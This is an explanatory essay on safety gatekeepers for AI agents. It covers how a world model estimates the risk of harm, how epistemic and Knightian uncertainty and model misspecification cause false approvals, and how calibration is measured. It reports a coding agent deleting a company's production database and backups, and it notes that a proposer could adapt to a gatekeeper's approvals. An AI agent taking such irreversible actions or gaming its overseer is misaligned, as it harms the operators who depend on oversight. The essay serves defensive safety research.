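# Uncertainty in safety gatekeepers: how a world model can know enough about its own ignorance to refuse an action

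## How a gatekeeper approves or refuses an action

A safety gatekeeper approves or refuses each action proposed by another system, called the proposer, before the action is carried out. The proposer may be a software agent, a robot's control policy or a person. The gatekeeper checks the action's predicted effects against a standard for what is acceptable, regardless of how the proposer chose the action.

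Robots have had safety filters of this sort for some time, and coding agents now run behind similar gates. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, uses "gatekeeper" for a more ambitious system, an AI whose job is to fully understand the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and hold the agent to agreed specifications. Full understanding is a demanding standard, because a gatekeeper that learned its world model from data will have gaps in that model. How it handles a proposed action that falls into one of those gaps therefore matters a great deal.

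### From proposal to verdict

The proposer first submits an action and its context, for example "delete everything in this folder" on a particular server at a particular time.

A world model then predicts the action's consequences. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes a world model as an internal representation that lets a system interpret its environment and anticipate how it may change. A gatekeeper needs to predict what would happen if someone took a particular action in a particular situation, which is harder than forecasting what usually happens. In Zou's example, a model that has learned that poor visibility goes together with collisions may still not help in working out how safety changes when visibility deteriorates during a drive.

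The safety specification defines which outcomes count as harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats harm as an event that either occurs or does not, written H = 1 or H = 0, and leaves open what that event is. On a server, it might be the loss of a file that somebody needs, with no surviving copy. This definition still needs a baseline for comparison, because a failing disk might have lost the file even if the AI had done nothing. Dalrymple's sample specification handles such cases by limiting the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

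Finally a rule compares the predicted risk with a limit. In the version that Bengio and colleagues study (they call the component a guardrail), the gatekeeper refuses an action when

P(H = 1 | context, action) > C,

where C is the highest acceptable probability of harm. With C = 0.05, a predicted risk of 0.03 passes and a predicted risk of 0.08 does not.

The limit applies to each action separately, but the risk accumulates. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions in a row, each with a 0.1 probability of harm, have about a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. At 0.05 per action, the chance is still about 72%. An agent that issues hundreds of commands may therefore be likely to cause harm even under a limit that seems strict for a single command.

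### False approvals and false refusals

The rule uses predicted risk, which can be wrong. The gatekeeper may therefore approve an action whose true risk is above the limit (a false approval) or refuse one whose true risk is below it (a false refusal).

False approvals and false refusals are both hard to detect afterwards. An action with a true risk of 0.3 causes no harm seven times in ten, so most false approvals of that kind leave no harm for the logs to record. Harm after an approved action does not prove that the approval was false, since an action with a true risk of 0.01 sometimes causes harm too. False refusals are hard to detect because nobody finds out what the refused action would have done.

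A gatekeeper can avoid ever approving a dangerous action by refusing everything, or avoid ever refusing a safe one by approving everything. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones, and proves that no algorithm can be both for any non-trivial dangerous class of the kind it considers. Such an algorithm could decide which programs belong to the class, which an earlier lemma in the paper shows is impossible. A finite blacklist cannot even be sound, because the dangerous class is infinite and every list omits some of its members.

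This result rules out perfectly sorting all possible programs. A gatekeeper could still block every dangerous program along with some harmless ones, but the result gives no estimate of how many harmless ones it would block. A designer therefore has to accept some errors and should decide which kind to prefer.

The decision turns on cost. Let L be the loss if harm occurs, R the cost of blocking an action that would have gone well, and p the true probability of harm. Approving costs pL on average and refusing costs (1 − p)R. The two are equal when

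p = R / (R + L).

A limit of 0.05 therefore suits someone who considers the harm 19 times as bad as losing the action. If the harm is 99 times as bad, the limit should be 0.01.

L is large when an action cannot be undone. If a gatekeeper wrongly approves deleting a file that has a backup, engineers can restore it in an hour and learn something about the gatekeeper. Without a backup, the company loses the file's value, and the engineers learn about the gatekeeper too late to save the file. A false refusal usually leaves the action available, because someone can inspect the folder and submit the command again tomorrow.

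Refusing an action is usually safe, but not always. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use would not be safe. They propose a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. In a setting like that, a gatekeeper that refuses an action has to substitute a safer one, which carries its own risk.

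### Hypotheses, evidence and unfamiliar situations

So far the predicted risk has been a single number, but that number is normally based on several competing accounts of how the world responds to actions. Each complete account is a hypothesis (Bengio and colleagues say "theory"). For example, if a house has an unlabelled switch on the wall, one hypothesis is that it controls a lamp, and another is that it cuts the power to a freezer full of food.

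The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before considering the evidence at hand. If most switches in such houses control lamps, the lamp hypothesis might get a prior of 0.8 and the freezer hypothesis 0.2.

The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence. Suppose someone flicks the switch for a second and a faint humming stops. The probability of that observation is, say, 0.1 if the switch controls a lamp and 0.9 if it controls the freezer. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the lamp and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the freezer. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.26, makes the posteriors add up to one. They are about 0.31 for the lamp and 0.69 for the freezer, so the freezer is now the more likely hypothesis.

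All of this assumes that past experience is relevant to the case. A situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which the model was trained. A model that learned about switches from family homes is out-of-distribution in a hospital ward, where a similar switch might control a ventilator. The model can fail to detect the difference and return "lamp, 0.8" just as confidently as before. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine learning methods are prone to being "confidently incorrect in novel situations".

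### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, seventeen researchers argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers may miss a fault, and the conditions of use may drift away from those of the test. The researchers define a family of designs in which a system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components.

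The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI against the specification relative to the world model and produces a guarantee. In the strongest case, this is a formal proof. Weaker versions give an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right answer with more computation. Some designs verify a whole policy before deployment. Others check each output as it comes, so the verifier fills the same role as a gatekeeper that compares the probability of harm with a limit.

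A safety proof holds only relative to the world model. If the model contains no backups, a proof that a cleanup command is harmless doesn't show that the command will leave the backups intact. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much.

This is also why Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. In Bayesian uncertainty, as in the switch example, each hypothesis has a probability that changes with the evidence. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which nobody can justify a probability. Suppose the harm from a deletion depends on whether the engineer on duty notices within the hour, and there are no records of how often engineers do. The model might give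 a risk of 0.01 if she notices and 0.2 if she does not, with no probabilities for averaging the two.

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as something that takes a state and an action and may return a set of probability distributions over what happens next, where an ordinary probabilistic model returns only one. They doubt anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check the specification against every one. In the example, the action would have to pass at 0.2 as well as at 0.01.

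Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own unreliability, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification within the model for n steps, then the policy meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 0.90 for ε = 0.001 and n = 100. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

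The second reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but the first assumes that somebody knows ε.

When a learned model is used in an unfamiliar situation, ε is in doubt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions and describes them as still challenging to construct.

ARIA has meanwhile changed course. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, which made a dedicated team building specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow much less valuable. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis rewritten in May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international consensus on such a workflow has become less likely, and moves £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. These are judgements about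 funding and politics, and neither document reports that gatekeeping failed a technical test. Ammann still requires the modelling framework to accommodate both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

### A cleanup command

Consider an agent that asks to run a cleanup command on a server. The command deletes everything in a folder, and a variable holds the path to that folder. The accepted risk is 0.05. After examining the available evidence, the gatekeeper has three hypotheses left:

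| Hypothesis | Situation on the server | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The folder holds temporary files only | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | The folder links to a live backup | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| C | The path variable is unset, so the command deletes far more | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The numbers are invented, but B and C resemble real cases. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call to the cloud provider removed the database and all volume-level backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports his explanation that the backups were on the same volume as the live data and that the provider's interface required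 no confirmation. An agent that knew only about the database would not have predicted the loss of the backups.

Hypothesis C resembles an older bug in the Linux version of Steam, the video game platform. Bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* describes a script with a line meant to delete everything under Steam's own data directory. When that directory was missing, the variable holding its path was empty, and the same line became an instruction to delete every file on the system. File permissions protected the operating system, but not the user's own files on any mounted drive.

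If the gatekeeper consults only hypothesis A, because it is by far the most probable, it finds a risk of 0.001, well below the limit of 0.05, and approves the command. This is a natural way to build a gatekeeper. Bengio and colleagues mention, as the simplest form of inference, a point estimate that puts all its weight on the most probable theory. The approval is correct if A is true, but it is a false approval if B or C is true, and the gatekeeper had given those two a combined probability of 0.1.

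To account for its own ignorance, a gatekeeper must represent its uncertainty, measure it correctly, and use it when deciding whether to approve an action. Here, representing uncertainty means keeping B and C in the model instead of reducing everything to one forecast. Measuring it correctly matters because a posterior of 0.08 for B is of little use if half the folders that look like this one link to live backups. The gatekeeper that approved the cleanup had B and C in its table, with their probabilities, but its approval rule didn't use them.

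## Three kinds of uncertainty about an action

*Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) defines intellectual humility as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. These limitations include gaps in knowledge, a bad memory and a tendency to draw hasty inferences. Owning a limitation means believing that one has it, admitting it, caring about it and acting accordingly. One example is a man who accepts that his most cherished beliefs leave out relevant evidence, yet keeps drawing inferences from them as if they were knowledge. He is aware of the limitation but doesn't own it. The gatekeeper that ignored hypotheses B and C had a similar fault.

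Humility in this sense differs from low confidence. Whitcomb and colleagues argue that underestimating one's strengths is neither necessary nor sufficient for humility. A person can judge her strengths accurately and still own her limitations, and a person with a low opinion of himself may not know what his limitations are. The opposite error is servility, in which a person sees hardly anything but his limitations.

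Suppose an engineer tries to account for a gatekeeper's uncertainty by adding 0.04 to every risk it predicts, with the limit still at 0.05. The gatekeeper now refuses a routine action whose risk it had estimated at 0.02 from thousands of cases, because the adjusted risk of 0.06 is above the limit. It still approves the cleanup command, whose adjusted risk is 0.041. The adjustment lowers confidence in every prediction without identifying which predictions are weak.

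Software has no clear counterpart to caring about a limitation, or to the respect for other people that some critics want an account of humility to include. Baehr (2022) answers those critics in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*. A gatekeeper can still represent where its predictions are unreliable and change its verdicts accordingly. How it should change them depends on why the predictions are unreliable. The outcome may be a matter of chance, the gatekeeper may be uncertain which of its hypotheses is true, or none of its hypotheses may be true.

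### Chance and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about whether a fair coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric, because studying the coin for longer does not help. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic, because a dictionary can resolve it.

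Actions X and Y each have a 5% risk of harm. Action X restarts an old service, and one in twenty of its many thousands of past restarts lost a customer's order. Action Y runs a new script. A reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the script has a bug that would corrupt a record in one run out of ten. The average risk of Y is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

A gatekeeper that refuses only when the average risk is above 0.05 approves both actions. Approving X is correct because its true risk is 0.05, which is within the limit. The true risk of Y is either 0 or 0.10, so approving it has an even chance of being a false approval.

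Over 25 runs, X has about a 72% chance of causing harm at least once, as before. For Y the chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁵), or about 46%. Both cause 1.25 harms on average, but Y causes none half the time and an average of 2.5 the other half. The calculation for X treats the runs as independent, but uncertainty about a single bug applies to every run together.

Evidence can also change Y's risk. After ten harmless runs, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the bug from 0.5 to about 0.26, and the risk of the next run to 2.6%. One corrupted record proves that the bug exists and raises the risk to 10%. A better way to check for the bug is to read the script or run it on a copy of the data. By contrast, ten more harmless restarts would add no new information about X.

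Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who must decide at once, but that people can often refuse or delay a decision. A gatekeeper can nearly always refuse or delay, so the source matters to it.

The usual measure of the two parts uses entropy. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 when the outcome is certain. The entropy of a prediction that averages over several hypotheses splits into two terms:

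total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information between outcome and hypothesis.

Expected entropy is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which hypothesis was true, so it measures chance. Mutual information is the rest of the uncertainty, and it measures ignorance. It also equals the average amount that one outcome would reveal about the hypothesis.

The total entropy is H(0.05), about 0.286 bits, for both actions. X has only one hypothesis, so its expected entropy is also 0.286 bits and its mutual information is zero. For Y, the expected entropy is 0.5 × H(0) + 0.5 × H(0.10) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.469, or about 0.234 bits, which leaves 0.052 bits of mutual information.

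A much larger share of the uncertainty about the cleanup command comes from ignorance. Its three hypotheses give an average risk of about 0.044, close to that of X and Y, and a total entropy of 0.26 bits. About two thirds of that entropy is mutual information, which checking the folder's links and the path variable could remove. A learned world model seldom comes with an explicit list of hypotheses, so engineers often estimate the mutual information from the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained models.

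### When nobody can justify the odds

The figures for Y depend on the reviewer being able to give even odds. If she has no basis for any particular odds, her uncertainty about the bug is Knightian, like the uncertainty about whether the engineer on duty would notice a deletion.

Daniel Ellsberg made this kind of uncertainty famous in 1961 with bets on urns. In one version, a known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and an unknown urn holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Many people would rather bet on red from the known urn than from the unknown one, and the same people would also rather bet on black from the known urn. No single probability of red in the unknown urn fits both preferences, because the first implies that it is below 0.5 and the second implies that it is above 0.5.

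A set of probabilities does fit these preferences. If the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 0 to 1, someone who judges each bet by its worst case rates both bets on the unknown urn at 0 and both bets on the known urn at 0.5. The preferences violate expected utility theory, and by themselves they show only how people choose.

A separate argument for sets is that a single distribution represents ignorance badly. Suppose someone knows only that the side of a cube is between 1 and 2 metres, and treats every length as equally likely. The volume is then between 1 and 8 cubic metres, with about a 65% chance of being in the lower half of that range. Treating the lengths as equally likely has made smaller volumes more likely, although the person has no evidence for that. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who give this example, add that averaging also hides ignorance. The probability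 of heads is 0.5 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown.

They describe a remedy from the theory of imprecise probabilities, which Walley set out in 1991. It replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set. Bayes' rule updates every prior in the set, and each prediction becomes an interval. Suppose the reviewer will say only that the probability of the bug is between 0.2 and 0.8. The risk of Y is then between 2% and 8%, and after 25 harmless runs it falls to between about 0.2% and 2.2%. The gatekeeper's decision rule determines which end of the interval it should compare with its limit.

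A wider set is more cautious, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an objection by Lassiter that a set expressing complete ignorance may make learning impossible. If the set includes a prior that gives the bug a probability of 1, no number of harmless runs will lower that probability, and the top of the interval stays at 10%. A gatekeeper that used only the top of the interval would refuse Y for ever. Somebody has to leave out the extreme priors, and that takes some of the judgement that the reviewer felt unable to make.

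### When every hypothesis is false

Even a set of priors covers only the hypotheses on the list. In the cleanup example, the probabilities of A, B and C sum to one. Suppose a nightly job actually copies the folder to the backup, including deletions, so that emptying the folder this afternoon empties the backup by morning. This hypothesis is not in the table, so Bayes' rule will never give it any probability. A model is misspecified when none of the hypotheses it can express is true.

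A misspecified model can appear to have no ignorance left even though its predictions are wrong. Suppose the bug in the new script corrupts a record in 30% of runs, but the model includes only the hypotheses 0% and 10%. The first corrupted record rules out 0%, so the posterior probability of 10% becomes 1 and the mutual information drops to zero. The model then predicts a 10% risk for every later run, however many records the script corrupts.

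Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider this kind of uncertainty very difficult to capture, let alone quantify, because it would require weighing whole families of hypotheses against each other. A large neural network can express so many hypotheses that one of them probably comes close to the truth, but finding that one takes more data. A designer who chooses such a flexible model therefore reduces misspecification but adds uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. Flexibility is also of little use when the world changes after training, just as an estimate of a coin's bias is no use once somebody has swapped the coin.

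Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for a flaw without knowing what it is. They discuss expert reports that assign a very low probability to a catastrophe. Such a report really gives the probability of the catastrophe on condition that its argument is sound, and the argument may be flawed. In a gatekeeper's terms,

P(harm) = P(harm | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(harm | model flawed) × P(model flawed).

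Suppose a world model puts the risk of an action at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possible flaw, so refining the model's own estimate would hardly change the total. Ord and colleagues give an example with a reported risk of one in a billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand risk given the flaw. The overall risk in their example is just over one in a million.

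*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Mangano gave probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes. Even if the chance of a flaw in his reasoning were one in a billion, and the risk given a flaw were also one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw would add 10⁻¹⁸ to the probability of disaster, which is 22 orders of magnitude more than his estimate.

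It is hard to estimate how often careful reasoning contains a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail. For a gatekeeper on a server, the theory might be an account of how the operating system deletes files, and the model a description of this particular machine. The calculation is the code that works out the risk. Bugs in code can go unnoticed for years. One in Java's standard binary search went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

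When a risk estimate is one in a million, nearly any correction raises it, because there is almost no room below it. Ord and colleagues grant that for arbitrary estimates, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Their argument therefore has little effect on moderate risks. If the predicted risk is 3% and the limit is 5%, a 1% chance of a flaw with a one-in-a-thousand risk attached makes no practical difference.

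At ordinary limits, the correction matters when the model is quite likely to be flawed and harm is likely if it is flawed. This was true of the gatekeeper that used only hypothesis A. A had a 0.1 chance of being false, and the average risk under B and C was 0.43, so the overall risk was about 0.044, or 44 times the 0.001 that the gatekeeper used.

In that example, B and C supplied the second half of the formula, but with real misspecification nothing in the model supplies it. Ord and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone will get accurate values for the two terms, and they observe that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, since that would require another argument. A designer can still make a rough estimate from outside the model by counting how often it has failed in similar cases. A second model based on independent assumptions also helps, because the chance that both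 models are flawed is lower than the chance that a single model is.

### What counts as chance

The distinction between chance and ignorance is less firm than it looks from X and Y. If someone records the queue length before each restart, they might discover that X loses an order only when the queue is nearly full. The gatekeeper could then check the queue to see whether X might lose an order, where before it could only treat the loss as a 5% chance.

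Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of data overlap when the learner sees one feature and separate when it sees two. They conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depend on the setting, including the available observations and the hypotheses under consideration. Adding a feature tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because a richer model takes more data to fit.

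*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which a common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data can reduce, fails. All the training data come from one situation, where the outcomes are fair coin flips. In a second situation, a hidden bit completely determines the outcome, but that bit has no influence on the training data. A model predicting the outcome in the second situation is uncertain by exactly one bit. All of this uncertainty is epistemic when measured by mutual information, yet no amount of training data reduces it, while a single observation from the second situation removes it.

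Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more of the same data would reduce and the kind that only data from another source would reduce. A gatekeeper could easily face the second kind. It could have logs of ten thousand deletions on test servers without backups and still have no evidence about what a deletion does to a live backup. Checking the production server's backup settings might be enough to find out.

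Relevant cases may also be rare rather than absent. Young proves, for a noisy version of the example, that n observations teach a model almost nothing unless relevant cases make up at least about 1/n of them. If one deletion in a hundred thousand touches a live backup, ten thousand logs will probably contain no such deletion.

A defender of the textbook definition can reply that epistemic uncertainty is the part that *some* data could reduce. Young answers that this concedes the point, because one then has to specify which data. Young's answer is sound, and specifying the data is also useful. Otherwise, a gatekeeper that reports high epistemic uncertainty could trigger the collection of ten thousand more logs from the test servers that do nothing to reduce it.

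In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the two-way division. They object that researchers use the two terms for several quantities that need not agree, such as the noise in the data and the entropy that a model's predictions would still have after unlimited training. Mutual information only estimates how much unlimited training would reduce the entropy of the predictions, and the estimate can be poor when there is little data, even for very simple models that apply Bayes' rule exactly.

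Mutual information can differ greatly from the actual change in entropy. For action Y, it is 0.052 bits, which is the average fall in entropy from learning whether there is a bug. The entropy actually falls by 0.286 bits if there is no bug and rises by 0.183 bits if there is one, because the outcome is harder to predict at a 10% risk than at a 5% risk.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from the decision and the loss from getting it wrong. The uncertainty in a belief is then the expected loss of the best action under that belief. This is the variance when the task is to estimate a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the logarithmic score. A gatekeeper has to approve or refuse an action, so neither measure quite suits it.

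Suppose again that harm is 19 times as bad as losing a good action, which gives the limit of 0.05. Measured in lost good actions, approving Y has an expected loss of 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, the same as refusing it. If the gatekeeper first learned whether the bug exists, it could approve a clean script with no loss and refuse a faulty one with an expected loss of 0.9, for an average of 0.45. Learning this would cut the expected loss by more than half, although mutual information makes up only 18% of Y's entropy. For X the expected loss is also 0.95, but the gatekeeper already knows the rate of harm, so it cannot reduce the loss by learning it.

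A gatekeeper therefore doesn't need a fixed boundary between chance and ignorance. It needs to know whether an observation made before the action would change the verdict, and whether that observation is worth the effort. Reading Y's script is worth up to half as much as avoiding one lost action. No comparable observation is available for X until somebody thinks of measuring the queue. When no such observation exists, the gatekeeper has to decide with the uncertainty it has, whether that is called chance or ignorance.

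This reasoning covers only hypotheses the model can express, so it cannot reveal the nightly job that empties the backup. A low uncertainty score is not evidence that no such job exists. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's uncertainty alone does not show whether to trust the model, and that people need to check its predictions against something outside it.

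## Calibration and what it guarantees

The most direct outside check on a gatekeeper is to compare the risks it predicts with the harms that follow. Suppose engineers collect all the actions to which it assigned a risk of 3%. If about 3% of them caused harm, and predictions match frequencies equally well at every other level of risk, the gatekeeper is calibrated. In symbols,

P(H = 1 | predicted risk = p) = p for every p.

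Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the same definition for classifiers, where the probability is the classifier's confidence that its chosen label is correct. They point out that a finite sample isn't enough to compute the accuracy at each confidence level exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. In practice, people sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy.

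### Measuring calibration

Suppose engineers run 1,000 proposed actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the server. On the live server, refused actions have no outcomes, so the logs could test only the predictions below the limit. The sandbox gives these (invented) results:

| Average predicted risk | Actions | Harms | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800 | 8 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 150 | 15 | 0.10 |
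| 0.20 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots each bin's observed frequency against its average prediction. If the gatekeeper is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the middle point lies well above it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between prediction and frequency, weighted by the number of actions in each bin. The only gap here is 0.06, in a bin with 15% of the actions, so the ECE is 0.15 × 0.06 = 0.009. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.06, and Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications.

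With a limit of 0.05, the gatekeeper would have approved all 150 actions in the middle bin, and one in ten of them caused harm, even though the ECE is less than one percentage point. Wider bins can hide the problem in the maximum error too. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, so the lowest runs from 0 to 0.067 and would merge the first two rows of the table. The ECE would still be 0.009, but the maximum error would fall from 0.06 to 0.009. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, notes that ECE with fixed bins depends on the choice of bins and can be substantially biased. The study uses ECE only as a secondary check, with bins that each hold the same number of cases.

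Two older measures need no bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − H)², with H = 1 for harm as before. The log score is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the gatekeeper gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

The Brier and log scores treat rare harms very differently. If harm occurs after a predicted risk of 0.05, the Brier penalty is 0.90 and the log penalty is 3.0. At a predicted risk of 0.001, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the log penalty rises to 6.9. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) list this insensitivity to small probabilities as a drawback of the Brier score, and overemphasis on small probabilities as a drawback of the log score. The log score's drawback is smaller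 for a gatekeeper, because its worst mistakes are harms to which it assigned almost no probability.

### The base-rate forecaster

A gatekeeper can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing safe actions from dangerous ones. Suppose that of 1,000 proposed actions, 900 are harmless and 100 each have a 50% chance of causing harm. The overall rate of harm is 5%, so a gatekeeper that predicts 0.05 for every action has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If the limit on predicted risk is 0.05, it approves all 1,000 actions, and about 50 cause harm. Lowering the limit to 0.04 makes it refuse them all, including the 900 harmless ones.

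A second gatekeeper predicts 0 for the harmless actions and 0.5 for the others. It is also calibrated, but it refuses exactly the 100 dangerous actions. ECE cannot distinguish the two gatekeepers, whereas the Brier score can. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 here. Reliability measures miscalibration and is zero for both gatekeepers. Resolution measures how far the frequency of harm in each bin is from the base rate. It is zero for the first gatekeeper and 0.0225 for the second, which gives Brier scores of 0.0475 and 0.025.

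### The Bayesian who expects to be calibrated

Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* implies that a gatekeeper that applies Bayes' rule correctly should expect to be calibrated in the long run. In the paper, a forecaster states each day the probability of rain on the next, using everything observed so far. A critic chooses which days to test, deciding on each day before its weather is known. If the test goes on forever, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days, both taken over the tested days, shrinking to zero.

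Each evening, the forecaster expects the difference between the next day's outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) and his forecast to be zero on average. The critic knows no more than he does when she chooses a day, so her choice doesn't change that expectation. Over many days, positive and negative differences should cancel.

However, the probability of 1 is calculated from the forecaster's own beliefs. In a comment printed with the article, Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are consistent, but they will soon turn out to be wrong. To guarantee that forecasts are actually calibrated, Dawid must also assume that the forecaster's model includes the true distribution and that his prior doesn't exclude it. The theorem therefore doesn't protect a gatekeeper whose world model is misspecified.

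Dawid saw a worse problem, which is that the forecaster can never conclude from his failures that he is miscalibrated, because he gives probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run. Even if the temperature has exceeded his median forecast on 80% of days, he must still give probability one half to it exceeding tomorrow's median. Correcting his forecasts would contradict the probabilities he started with. Dawid considered this harmless in a statistical system built by people, because they use it tentatively and will modify or discard it once its predictions conflict with reality. A Bayesian gatekeeper therefore needs engineers who compare its predictions with outcomes and are willing to override its probabilities.

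No fixed forecasting rule can be calibrated in every possible world. Oakes (1985) showed that for any such rule, the chance of rain can depend on the forecast in a way that makes the rule miscalibrated. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, gives a simple example in which it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5. He also proves that a given forecaster fails on most sequences of outcomes, in a topological sense of "most". Forecasters who randomise can stay calibrated in some variants of this setup.

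The weather does not react to forecasts, and Belot himself sees no special problem here for a pragmatic statistician. The problem is more worrying for a gatekeeper, because a proposer that learns which actions get approved can react to the gatekeeper's predictions.

### Calibration within groups

The critic in Dawid's theorem may choose any test set, and some choices are much more revealing than others. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster treats the days as independent and predicts roughly the overall frequency of rain. He passes the ordinary test, but if rain tends to follow rain, he fails when the critic selects only the days after a rainy one.

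A gatekeeper can fail in the same way. Suppose it has approved 10,000 actions, each with a predicted risk of 1%, and 100 of them caused harm, so it is calibrated. Of the 9,900 actions that were of familiar kinds, 80 caused harm, or about 0.8%. Of the 100 that were novel, 20 caused harm, or 20%. The gatekeeper slightly overestimated the risk of familiar actions and underestimated the risk of novel ones by a factor of twenty. With a risk limit of 5%, it was right to approve the familiar actions as a class but should have refused the novel ones.

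Calibration within groups adds the group to the definition:

P(H = 1 | predicted risk = p, group = g) = p for every p and every g.

The gatekeeper fails this test for the group of novel actions. Multicalibration is a stricter condition that requires calibration within every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap, such as novel actions, actions on production servers and actions proposed at night. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) compares it to Dawid's 1985 condition that a forecaster must be calibrated on every subsequence a computer program could select.

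*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) recounts Dawid's proof that two forecasters who both satisfy the 1985 condition must come to agree almost everywhere, given infinite data. With finite data, someone has to choose how to group the cases. A deletion at 3 a.m. by a new agent on an old server belongs to several groups with different rates of harm, and splitting the logs finely enough to account for all these differences leaves hardly any cases in each subgroup. This is the reference class problem, an old difficulty in the philosophy of probability.

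The group must also be recognisable before the action. "Actions that turned out badly" is useless as a group because its members are known only afterwards, and Dawid's theorem excludes it. "Novel actions" qualifies only if the system can detect novelty in advance.

### Calibration for decisions

Decision calibration concerns the losses that result from the gatekeeper's verdicts. A gatekeeper is decision-calibrated for a set of decision rules if, for each rule, the average loss it predicts from following the rule equals the actual average loss.

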